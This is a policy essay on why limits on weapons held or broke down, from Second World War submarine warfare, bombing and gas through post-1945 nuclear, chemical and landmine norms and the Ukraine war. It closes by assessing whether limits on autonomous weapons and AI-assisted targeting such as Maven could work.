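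The Royal Navy saw submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. It expected battleships to decide a war at sea, and it trained its submariners to gather intelligence and attack warships when they could. Its first submarine accident of the war came on 10 September, when HMS Triton torpedoed another British submarine, the Oxley, by mistake. British submarines had been good at hunting other submarines in the First World War, and even their listening gear was designed for it.

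On 12 December the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen at about 2,000 yards. The Salmon surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove it off. According to Legro, the Bremen was carrying troops, so the Salmon could lawfully have sunk it without warning. The Salmon's captain reported that he had no special orders about the Bremen and considered himself bound by international law, which his superiors had specifically stressed.

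These two cases support Legro by suggesting that clear orders are not enough, since both captains had them. But they involve only two men, and Lemp met the Athenia in the first hours of the war, while the captain of the Salmon had had three months to get used to it. By the spring of 1940 Britain was also attacking German merchant ships without restriction, so a culture that disliked this use of submarines delayed the change by some months but did not prevent it.

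### Bombs on Mönchengladbach and London

On the night of 11 May 1940, the day after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, British bombers attacked the German town of Mönchengladbach. The government may not have approved the raid. Another followed on 14 May, and on 15 May the cabinet officially allowed the Royal Air Force (RAF) to bomb targets in Germany. Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's, yet it did not retaliate against Britain.

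Legro attributes this mainly to the culture of the Luftwaffe. German military thinking centred on the land battle, and the air force's plans consistently put strategic bombing third, after destroying enemy air power and supporting the army and navy. Even its heavy bombers had to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing. When British bombs fell on the Ruhr, the Luftwaffe was busy helping the army in France. At least one historian, Williamson Murray, disagrees and thinks the Luftwaffe did emphasise strategic bombing.

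An episode in Sallagar is harder to reconcile with the theory. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, wanted to retaliate for the British raids, but Hitler dismissed the idea. Hitler said that somebody in Britain must have lost his head over the disaster in France, or that the RAF had acted without the cabinet. If German restraint had come from an aversion within the air force, its commander should not have been the one asking to retaliate. Legro expects someone who does not want to escalate to interpret an attack charitably, as Hitler did, but Hitler's motive seems to have been political. He expected Britain to come to terms and was already thinking about Russia. The Luftwaffe was also unprepared for a bombing campaign, which may have made it easier for him to refuse.

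Britain responded very differently to a German bombing accident. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed an aircraft factory and oil installations about 20 miles east of London and dropped their bombs on the city, killing four people but doing little damage. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and about 100 bombers set off for Berlin. Hitler was furious with the German crews responsible and sent them to the infantry, a much harsher punishment than Lemp got for sinking the Athenia.

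There was good reason to suspect an accident, since a government planning to break an important limit would be unlikely to send only twelve planes. Churchill may not have cared whether it was one. In July he had asked about preparing to bomb Berlin by 1 September, in case Germany attacked London. Legro traces his interest in bombing to the RAF, which had built its identity on strategic bombing since the First World War. Its early chief, Hugh Trenchard, thought the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1, and he kept officers who agreed with him. RAF intelligence reported large effects on German morale, apparently without much evidence. Churchill had doubted for years that terrorising civilians could win a war, but by 8 July 1940, two months after he became prime minister, he saw no way to win except "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy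 bombers".

The RAF made city bombing look better than it was, but Britain had also just lost its main ally on the continent and had few other ways to attack Germany. An RAF less devoted to bombing might have used its planes against the invasion ports or in the battle at sea. That would more likely have delayed city bombing than prevented it.

On 7 September Germany began its mass attacks on London, which Hitler presented as reprisals for the raids on Berlin. Sallagar considers this a spurious excuse and thinks Germany would have escalated anyway. Hitler had threatened an invasion of Britain that he did not want to risk and could not call off without ridicule, and destroying London offered a way out. If that is right, the stray bombs of 24 August changed the timing of the escalation and gave each side an account of who started it, but they hardly caused it.

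### Gas incidents that nobody wanted to use

Gas accidents happened throughout the war, and officials worked hard to play them down. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army assumed, correctly but more from hope than evidence, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Ochsner, the head of the German chemical troops, remembered the finding as "a great relief". When the foreign ministry wanted to publicise the incident, General Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped it.

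In the summer of 1941, the German command received five reports that Soviet forces had used gas. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The command decided there was too little objective evidence, conceded that a single gas bomb might have fallen, and took no action.

British officials did much the same. In late 1940 the War Office heard that Italy might be about to use gas in Ethiopia, and ordered its commanders not to publicize it if it happened. In 1942 it had reports from China that left little doubt that Japan had used gas, and decided to ignore them.

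The worst accident was at Bari in Italy in December 1943. German bombs hit an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs, which the Allies had brought in case they needed to retaliate. The raid killed around 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, many of them from gas in the air and water. Censors kept the cause out of medical reports. Later, at Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied depot and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

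Legro attributes this to what soldiers on both sides thought of gas. British army officers remembered it from the First World War as a weapon that complicated the battlefield and gave civilian chemists a say in how to fight. The RAF was more open to gas but did not want to carry it in place of explosive and incendiary bombs. German officers planned to win by moving fast, and gas slowed an army down and clogged its supply lines. It also required central control, whereas the German system left many decisions to junior commanders.

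These incidents are good evidence that officers did not want a gas war, but some are weak tests of how a country reacts to a violation. The gas at Bari was the Allies' own, so they had nothing to avenge and were mostly trying not to alarm the Germans. At Jasło the German army was about to defeat Poland and had little reason to complicate its campaign. Anzio is a better test, because the German commander would have been at a disadvantage if the Allied officer had been lying.

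### How well the four explanations did

Legro summarised his results in a table showing whether each explanation leads one to expect an accident or an inadvertent escalation, and what happened.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional theory | Culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarines, Oxley | unclear | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
| British submarines, Bremen | no | no | yes | no | no |
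| German submarines, Athenia | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bombing by Britain | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bombing by Germany | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Gas, Britain | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gas, Germany | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases, and traditional theory does so in three. Friction and the security dilemma each make a clear prediction in only six cases, and each is correct in two of them.

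The score slightly overstates the support for culture. Traditional theory predicts escalation every time, and Legro concedes that it cannot be told apart from his own theory when a service likes the weapon. The evidence that distinguishes them comes from the four cases of restraint. One concerns a single submarine captain, and another is the German bombing decision, in which Hitler overruled Göring. The other two concern gas, where fear of retaliation is an obvious rival explanation.

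Legro does not include a column for that fear because his subject is escalation that neither side wanted, but explaining why the three limits ended differently still requires considering it.

### Retaliation and usefulness

The three outcomes fit fairly well with how exposed each side was to retaliation. At sea, Germany had little to lose from retaliation in kind, because the British surface fleet cleared much of its merchant shipping from the oceans early in the war, while Britain depended on its ships. In the air, Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing as late as 7 May 1940 because the German air force was stronger. That argument no longer applied after 7 September, because the Luftwaffe was already bombing London as heavily as it could.

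Throughout the war, both sides still had something to lose by starting gas warfare. In May 1942 Stalin feared that Germany was about to use gas on the Soviet Union, and Churchill publicly promised to answer any such attack as if it had fallen on Britain. The Museum of Tolerance's *Pressing at the Limits* quotes his warning, which cited Britain's "great and growing" air power. According to Legro, the British chiefs of staff were appalled, partly because they could not check whether a Soviet report of German gas was true. A false report might have committed Britain to starting the gas war it was trying to prevent.

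Legro's best evidence against this explanation is Britain's response to Japanese gas attacks in China. In 1942 the British ignored the attacks because they feared that responding would bring gas to India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept evidence of the attacks, which suggests that they disliked the weapon itself. However, they refused in late June 1944, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when they had good reason not to give Germany an excuse to use gas on crowded beaches.

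Germany's behaviour in 1945 is harder to explain by fear of retaliation. In a repeated game, a limit should be weakest when one side is facing defeat, but the German military became more careful with its gas. It gave gas stocks priority in scarce transport so that they would not fall into enemy hands or cause an incident. After an accident at a depot in April contaminated the land for 20 kilometres around, the military proposed telling the Allies where the other depots were, but Hitler refused. One historian suggests that he may have ordered gas attacks that his officers did not carry out. If so, the limit survived because it depended on officers and officials who expected to be alive after the war, or who did not want to use gas.

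Military usefulness explains these outcomes less well. In September 1939 Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines and could keep about a third of them on station, while Dönitz thought he needed 300. Unrestricted attacks would have brought a few easy sinkings at the start but no great strategic gain, yet the limit on submarine warfare was the first to fall. Gas was most useful for slowing an advancing army, and by 1944 Germany was trying to slow two, but nobody used gas. The services' opinions of what was useful did matter, but those opinions came from what the services had chosen to train for and buy, which is close to what Legro means by culture.

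### A rule that crews could not follow at night

The difficulty of bombing accurately is a better rival explanation. In April 1940 the RAF confined its bombers mainly to night raids because too many were being shot down by day. Noble Frankland, a historian of the British bombing campaign whom Sallagar quotes, argues that this decision led inevitably to attacks on whole towns. Crews could not reliably find anything smaller at night. He thinks the alternative to bombing towns was to stop the strategic bombing of Germany.

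Sallagar traces how Britain gradually abandoned its limits on bombing. In May 1940 the cabinet still asked for targets "as closely related as possible to purely military establishments". A directive of 20 June added German forests, which were to be burned down. By 30 October the air force was choosing industrial targets inside large towns because bombing there would most affect the people living nearby. In February 1942 the cabinet made the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers, the main object of the campaign, though this mostly described what the bombers were already doing.

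He calls this escalation by omission. The May decision was the last chance to draw a sharp line, but it seemed a small step, and ministers believed they could stop whenever they liked. Afterwards the government could avoid deciding by leaving the choice of targets to its commanders. In early 1942, some British leaders still believed they were conducting precision bombing with regrettable side effects.

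In Schelling's terms, "no bombing of civilians" sounded in 1939 like a difference in kind, but bomber crews over the Ruhr on a dark night could only treat it as a matter of degree, because every raid on a factory killed some of the people who lived nearby.

The submarine rule had a related weakness. It allowed attacks on merchant ships, but a captain who obeyed it put his submarine in danger each time he attacked. Obeying the gas rule was almost no burden from day to day. An army could go on shelling, bombing and advancing without gas, and nobody had to identify a target correctly to comply.

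Legro's design holds the stakes of the war constant, but not how easy each limit was to follow. The limit on gas, the only one that survived, was also the only complete ban and the easiest to follow. That may explain its survival as much as culture does, and the two probably worked together. German submariners were trained to disregard a rule that was dangerous to obey. British airmen could not obey their rule at night, and under their doctrine the purpose of bombing was to damage morale. With gas, the rule was easy to follow and the services disliked the weapon. No case pairs an easy rule with a service that was enthusiastic about the weapon, so the comparison cannot show whether culture or ease of compliance matters more.

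### Marshall's proposal to use gas on Japan

American planning in 1945 comes closest to filling that gap, because the head of the army wanted to use gas. By May, Germany had surrendered and Japan had almost no way to retaliate against the American homeland. The United States was preparing to invade Japan in November and expected terrible fighting.

George Marshall, the army chief of staff, sought President Truman's approval for first use of gas that May. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles*, he did not propose to gas cities or large numbers of Japanese soldiers. In *Poison Gas*, a reply to a reader of American Heritage magazine, Bernstein (2024) writes that General Douglas MacArthur also wanted to use gas, and that the plan was to drop it from the air well before American ground troops attacked.

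Marshall raised the idea on 29 May with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and John McCloy, Stimson's assistant. The Arms Control Association (2015) describes both civilians as uneasy and uninterested in breaking with policy. Before his death in April, President Roosevelt had publicly promised that the United States would not use gas first, and had said that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed it. The United States never used lethal gas in the Pacific.

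Neither of the main explanations accounts for this very well. Fear of retaliation was much weaker than it had been in Europe, though Japan could still have used gas on the invading troops. The army's most senior officer was in favour, so military dislike of gas was not the obstacle. That leaves an established rule, which civilians did not want to be the ones to break. Legro's theory leaves little room for that kind of restraint, although he notes how odd the rule could be in practice: the Allies burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered gas illegitimate for the same job.

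At the same meeting the three men discussed the atomic bomb, which was likely to be ready by about early August. No one had made a rule against it. The war ended that month, after two atomic bombings and before the invasion, so we cannot know whether the refusal to use gas would have lasted through heavy American losses on the beaches.

### What this means for a new weapon

In 1939 Britain and Germany had stated limits on the use of submarines, bombing and gas, and both governments wanted to keep them, but only the limit on gas held. A government that wants to limit a new weapon therefore has to consider the people who will operate it, as well as the wording of the limit and whether the other side intends to keep it.

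Legro recommends that civilian experts, with authority from the top of government, review operational plans before a war and ask what beliefs are built into them. For a new weapon, they could start by asking which service will own it. In Britain, the army developed gas but disliked it, and the air force would not give up bomb loads for it. German submarines belonged to a force that had built its doctrine around sinking merchant ships. Training also matters, because a U-boat crew that first read about sparing liners in August 1939 had not had time to make it a habit.

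The review should also cover how much obeying the rule would disadvantage forces in combat. A requirement that an armed drone wait for a person's approval is easy to meet while the radio link works. When the enemy jams the link, a drone that waits may be lost, and its operators will be in much the same position as a submarine captain ordered to surface and search a merchant ship.

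## Which weapon limits have held since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Most armies have also kept to the ban on poison gas, with some serious exceptions. The ban on landmines has held less well. Five European countries that border Russia left it between December 2025 and February 2026.

### Nuclear weapons

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the long disuse of nuclear weapons to a taboo against using them. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out that, if she is right, people should still object to a nuclear strike even after learning that it would be cheap or useful.

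In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino report a survey experiment in which Americans showed only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. The respondents' opinions depended largely on how useful the weapons would be militarily.

Later surveys had similar results. In experiments in the United States and India, which their designer describes in Lawfare, people read about scenarios such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group with a deeply buried weapons laboratory. The country using the nuclear weapon varied at random. Between 37 and 54 percent supported the strike, and support was no lower when a partner country carried it out. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used versions of an Iran scenario that Sagan and Valentino had modelled on President Truman's choice in 1945. Answers varied with the context and the person, so it found no general human attitude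 to nuclear weapons. It warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis will hold back.

The surveys are evidence against the idea that the public finds nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence about leaders, who would have to deal with the consequences. None of the targets in the American and Indian experiments had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

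Fear of nuclear retaliation can't fully explain the restraint, because nuclear powers have also held back against countries that had no nuclear weapons. Costlow (2023), in *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, lists other possible reasons: other states might join the war, allies might withdraw their support, and a nuclear strike might look weak or lead hostile countries to build their own bombs. Costlow also includes moral objections but doubts that they count for much in Russia or China. Most of these reasons concern third parties. Where they explain the restraint, it is not a tacit limit between the two enemies, and the weaker side can do little to enforce it.

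The war in Ukraine has been the hardest recent test of the limit on using nuclear weapons. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025) finds Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats more prominent than even Nikita Khrushchev's, more than 60 years earlier. Yet in 2022 Russia withdrew from the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson without using a nuclear weapon, and Putin later denied having considered it. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, but American officials warned of "catastrophic" consequences. Poland's foreign minister claimed in 2024 that they had threatened to use conventional weapons to destroy every Russian position in Ukraine. China also denounced nuclear threats. Without records from the Kremlin, nobody can say which of these influenced Putin, or whether he was ever tempted to use a nuclear weapon.

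### Gas in Syria and Ukraine

The Geneva Protocol left states free to own gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans making and storing it, and it set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Gas is militarily useful. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of weapon bans from antiquity onward, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out that the mere threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and vision and worsen their aim. They think most states don't use gas because of the suffering it causes and because an enemy might respond with gas too.

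The worst violations fit the second reason, because the victims usually could not respond in kind. Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. In Syria, sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013. The Syrian government then joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and gave up its declared stocks. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations later held it responsible for more attacks, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Scharre and Lamberth write that Bashar al-Assad gassed his people without fear of retribution. This is slightly overstated, because the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun. But the threat of retaliation came from outside the war and didn't stop the attacks.

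The findings in Ukraine mostly concern CS, a tear gas and a much milder chemical. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples from the front contained CS, and it confirmed more cases in 2025, but it did not identify the user in those reports. The US State Department had already concluded in May 2024 that Russia was using tear gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions, as well as chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, which Russia denies.

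Police forces may use tear gas on rioters, but the convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The military ban has a purpose, because a soldier who sees a cloud drifting towards him can't tell tear gas from something deadlier, but Scharre and Lamberth call the distinction perverse. If the ban on gas erodes, tear gas is a likely starting point, because the simple rule of "no gas" is least clear there and a small unit can throw a grenade without its government's approval. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that this part of the ban is already weak, but not that Russia has abandoned the rest. Allison lists the open use of chemical weapons among the steps that Russia had avoided up to January 2025.

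### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to depend on them. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that the ban had worked remarkably well, though they admit it isn't obvious why a laser that blinds a soldier is worse than a bullet that kills him. They think the ban worked partly because it is narrow. It allows "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily, so an army can get much the same effect on the battlefield without breaking the rule. The ban also concerns what a weapon is meant to do, so it is less likely to go out of date than a rule about technical details.

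The ban on blinding lasers has lasted partly because states give up little by keeping it. The history of landmines suggests that a limit may weaken when states have to give up more.

The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, outlaws anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). The Baltic exits took effect that December. Poland's exit was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the danger from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in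 2022.

Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that goes to war during that time cannot complete it. A government that thinks it may need mines therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so it says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' yearly count, calls this unlawful. UN News (2025) reports signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, apparently including mines dropped by drones. The United States, which never joined the treaty, sent Ukraine mines in 2024, ending a 32-year moratorium on exports (Landmine Monitor, 2025). Mines and other explosives left behind by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the rise partly to new use and production.

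Russia never joined the mine treaty, and it has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The treaty is difficult for member states because it bars them from using mines even against an invader who lays them. The two countries that joined in 2025, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, do not expect a land invasion. Under the gas protocol, by contrast, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, so each could still threaten to use gas.

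About 160 countries remain in the mine treaty, and those that leave do not necessarily lay mines. Still, the exits weaken Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 conclusion that complete bans had largely controlled landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They also thought the mine treaty's success had probably made the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions possible. Failure may also spread from one treaty to the other. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munition treaty, citing its security, and three months later it gave notice that it would leave the mine treaty. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports that new threats of cluster-munition purchases and proliferation have arisen since.

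### What Russia and NATO left alone over Ukraine

No treaty sets out how far Western countries may go in helping Ukraine, or what Russia may do to stop them. Allison uses a scheme from Alexander George, who studied how the superpowers kept their rivalry under control, to describe the limits that emerged. George's "basic rule of prudence" was that neither superpower attacks the other's forces, though Soviet pilots had secretly broken it over Korea. He thought rivals improvise limits on weapons, targets, participants and territory under that rule.

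The basic rule held throughout the period Allison studied, from February 2022 to January 2025. NATO soldiers did not openly fight in Ukraine, NATO did not impose a no-fly zone, and no aircraft took off from NATO airfields to strike the Russian army. Russia did not attack NATO territory. The improvised limits, however, changed considerably.

| Limit on | Early in the war | By mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
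| Weapons | No American rockets that could reach Russia | F-16 fighters and long-range British, French and American missiles |
| Targets | Western weapons only for targets inside Ukraine, with doubts about Crimea | Western missiles also striking inside Russia |
| Participants | No NATO troops in combat | Still none openly, but thousands of North Koreans had fought for Russia |
| Territory | No major Ukrainian ground operation in Russia | A Ukrainian incursion into Russia's Kursk region, but no fighting on NATO territory |

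Ukraine's allies loosened their limits on missiles over about two and a half years. In May 2022 President Biden ruled out sending Ukraine rockets that could strike Russia. Britain supplied long-range Storm Shadow missiles in May 2023. In early 2024 the United States accepted the use of its longer-range ATACMS missiles against Crimea, and that spring, after Russia stepped up its attacks on the Kharkiv region, it allowed short-range strikes just across the border. It permitted deeper strikes in the autumn, after North Korean troops arrived. In May 2025 Ukraine's allies disclosed that they had lifted all remaining limits on range.

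American officials told the Washington Post that after each step they asked themselves, "there was no escalation or response—can we do the next thing?" Schelling described this tactic in 1966 as a way to wear down a boundary without ever presenting the enemy with a dramatic challenge. Sergei Markov, a Russian analyst, complained that Washington was cutting Russia's big red lines into "dozens of small thin red threads".

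Russia responded to the deeper strikes with a threat. In November 2024 it fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro. The missile can carry a nuclear warhead, but Russia took some care to avoid further escalation. It used a conventional warhead and notified the United States beforehand through a channel meant for reducing nuclear risks.

Most of the limits that failed were matters of degree. Nothing obvious separates a missile with a range of 300 kilometres from one with a range of 500. The limits that held were easier to recognise. For example, NATO soldiers are either openly fighting Russians or they aren't. Schelling's theory of focal points predicts this pattern.

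Another possible explanation is that the limit on direct combat held because it was mutual and both sides had a great deal to lose from ending it. Only Western governments kept the limits on missiles, while Russia was striking the whole depth of Ukraine with nearly every weapon it had. When those governments dropped the limits, Russia had little restraint left inside Ukraine to withdraw in return. Evidence from one war isn't enough to separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

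Russia's tolerance of one small step also gave the West only weak evidence about how it would react to the next, especially as Putin had said in 2021 that Russia would decide in each case where its red lines were. This vagueness helped Russia intimidate, but it left no line that anyone could recognise. In August 2024, when Ukrainian troops were in Kursk and Russia had not responded with nuclear weapons, President Zelensky said that the whole idea of Russian red lines had crumbled. Allison thinks the United States was too cautious from early 2023 on. That may be right, but the many empty warnings also made a serious one harder to notice.

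Ukraine could also break a limit that Russia and NATO both wanted. In May 2024 its drones hit two radar stations that warn Russia of a nuclear attack, which could have justified a nuclear response under the letter of Russian doctrine. American officials stressed that Ukraine had built the drones itself. A year later Ukraine destroyed a number of Russia's strategic bombers. The repeated game didn't include a partner like Ukraine, with its own reasons for crossing the line.

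### How often armies have kept the laws of war

A few famous cases can mislead, so systematic data helps. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, used data on the interstate wars of the twentieth century. Each case in the data is one side's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, such as prisoners, bombing or gas. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a later book draft, explains the scoring. Coders rated the seriousness and frequency of violations, each on a scale of one to four, and multiplied the two ratings. Morrow then grouped the results into four levels.

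In the draft, 947 cases are based on actual evidence. The side complied fully in 41 percent of them, committed only minor or infrequent violations in 32 percent, showed low compliance in 21 percent, and more or less ignored the rules in 6 percent.

Enemies tended to behave alike. Of 533 pairs of opponents on a given issue, 290 (54 percent) had the same level of compliance, and only 38 were more than one level apart. If the two sides' conduct had been unrelated, about a third of pairs would have been on the same level. This looks like reciprocity, and in the 2007 article the link is stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. But a brutal war can also make both armies behave badly without either copying the other. As Morrow acknowledges, the data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't list every violation in order.

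The article also finds that compliance is worse where individuals have more scope to break the rules. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or a civilian, while an attack with nerve gas usually needs stocks, special units and an order from high up. In the draft, compliance is best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with the rules on civilians.

The order seems plausible, but the way Morrow coded gas exaggerates the contrast. He counted a side as complying if his sources reported no use of gas, even if that side owned none, because he assumed it could have made some. But he left sides without an air force out of the bombing figures. The good record on gas therefore includes some armies that had none to use. Central control also helps only if the people at the centre want to keep the limit. Assad's government had central control of its sarin and still used it.

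How easily individual soldiers could break a limit on autonomous weapons depends on who sets the weapons' rules of attack. If headquarters writes and locks those rules, a violation is more like the use of nerve gas, which someone senior has to order. If a sergeant can switch a drone to attack whatever it finds, individuals can commit violations about as easily as they can with a rifle.

### Scoring autonomous weapons

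Scharre and Lamberth group the causes of success under desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable to states when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, whether because it causes cruel wounds, endangers civilians, or tends to destabilize a crisis or the social order. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can follow it, each side can verify the other's compliance, and few states have to agree. They add that restraint in battle depends on fear of reprisal, and that new bans tend to build on old ones.

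Some researchers think an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it works. Morrow's finding on joint ratification seems to contradict this, but his simple comparison of states that had and hadn't ratified shows hardly any difference in behaviour. A treaty may help mainly by making clear to both sides what counts as a violation.

The table shows how a limit on autonomous weapons scores on these factors. Most of the reasons for the scores on clarity, verification and the number of states come from Scharre and Lamberth, and the other scores are inferences from the cases above.

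| Factor | Prospects for a limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Poor | The weapons can keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link |
| Horribleness | Mixed | The wounds are ordinary, but mistakes could kill civilians or widen a war |
| Clarity | Poor | Autonomy comes in degrees, and "AI" has no agreed definition |
| Ability to comply | Mixed | A complete ban is simple to obey, but a rule requiring human approval is costly under jamming |
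| Verification | Poor | The forbidden part is software, which outsiders can't see |
| Number of states | Poor | Much of the technology is civilian and widely available |
| Fear of reprisal | Mixed | Equal enemies could reply in kind, if they could tell that the other had cheated |
| Earlier bans | Mixed | The mine treaty is a precedent, but states are leaving it |

Verification is probably the hardest of these. A guided missile that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could examine the software, but the owner could change it after they left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest some ways around this. States could ban a whole class of hardware, such as all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Such a ban might have been conceivable in 2022, but both armies in Ukraine now depend on these drones. States could also restrict advanced chips, but that would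 do little about a small drone that only has to recognise a truck.

A more promising idea is to regulate behaviour that others can see, such as how unmanned ships act near other vessels. Each navy could write its own software, and a rival would only have to watch the ship to check compliance. A later update could change how the ship behaved, but the rival would have some chance of noticing. The rule would not help with anything out of sight, such as the use of AI in nuclear command.

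The blinding-laser ban suggests aiming for a narrower limit than one on autonomy in general. States might give up one use they find especially repellent, such as machines that hunt individual people, and keep the uses they value most, such as automatic missile defences. They may not agree even to that in negotiations, and an army might be able to convert its permitted machines quickly to the banned use.

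The closest match to an autonomous weapon may be the landmine, which also kills without anybody deciding to fire at that moment. The mine treaty covers mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by hand, and many armies accepted that distinction for more than 25 years. The countries that have now left the treaty are the ones most afraid of invasion, and they would probably be the most reluctant to give up autonomous drones. The comparison is imperfect because a mine stays where somebody put it and doesn't search for targets.

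Some features of autonomous weapons have no close historical precedent. An army could turn thousands of permitted weapons into forbidden ones overnight by updating their software. The nearest precedent is the missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, which Cold War treaties dealt with by banning or limiting whole classes of missile. Morrow's distinction between state policy and the acts of individuals also doesn't cover a machine that attacks something neither its government nor its operator meant it to attack, yet the other side would still have to decide whether to retaliate.

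## What happens to a limit when targeting is automated

Armies already use software to find and choose targets, so they now have to build their limits into that software. An American pilot in 1950 could keep the limit on bombing China by remembering his orders and recognising the Yalu River. For a program to keep the same limit, somebody first has to turn it into data that the program can check.

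### One strike, from sensor to damage report

A strike goes through about six steps. Sensors collect images and signals, and an analyst or a program classifies what they show. Someone nominates an object as a target, a commander approves the attack, a crew or a computer releases the weapon, and analysts assess the damage.

The best-documented chain of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each one, and analysts check the labels. A user then selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the weapons that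 could hit it, based on factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

Ukraine's mid-range drones hit targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to the defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map. Onboard software then takes over, looks for military equipment, marks a target and steers the final dive.

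| Step | Maven Smart System | Ukrainian mid-range drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Software merges many feeds on one map | A camera on the drone films the area |
| Classification | Software labels objects and analysts check the labels | Software matches the video to learned patterns |
| Nomination | A person selects the target and software ranks the weapons | People choose the map square and software picks the target in it |
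| Approval | A person orders the strike | The ministry describes no approval after the software takes over |
| Release | The chosen aircraft or launcher attacks | Software steers the drone into the target |
| Assessment | People watch the surveillance feeds | The ministry does not describe this step |

Maven, as the Pentagon demonstrates it, is decision support. The Ukrainian drone becomes an autonomous weapon once it reaches the square.

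Public figures on timing mostly cover the whole targeting chain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. In earlier exercises, an American targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

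Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. That total doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many reviewers can work at once. If each target took one reviewer ten minutes, 21 people working eight-hour shifts could review 1,000 targets in a day. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

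### How to write a limit into the chain

The simplest way to encode a limit is an excluded area, a shape on the map in which the software rejects every target. A no-strike list does the same for particular places. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other protected sites in blue. Programmers can restrict a weapon to certain types of target, such as tanks or radars. They can also set a threshold for estimated civilian deaths, above which the software rejects a strike or sends it to a more senior officer.

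These rules fail in different ways. An excluded area is only as reliable as the software's estimate of where the target is. A restriction on target types depends on how well the classifier identifies them, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending the legality of autonomous weapons, accepts that an anti-tank weapon might attack heavy construction vehicles. A casualty threshold depends on an estimate of who is inside a building, and RUSI lists such estimates among the tasks armies use AI tools for.

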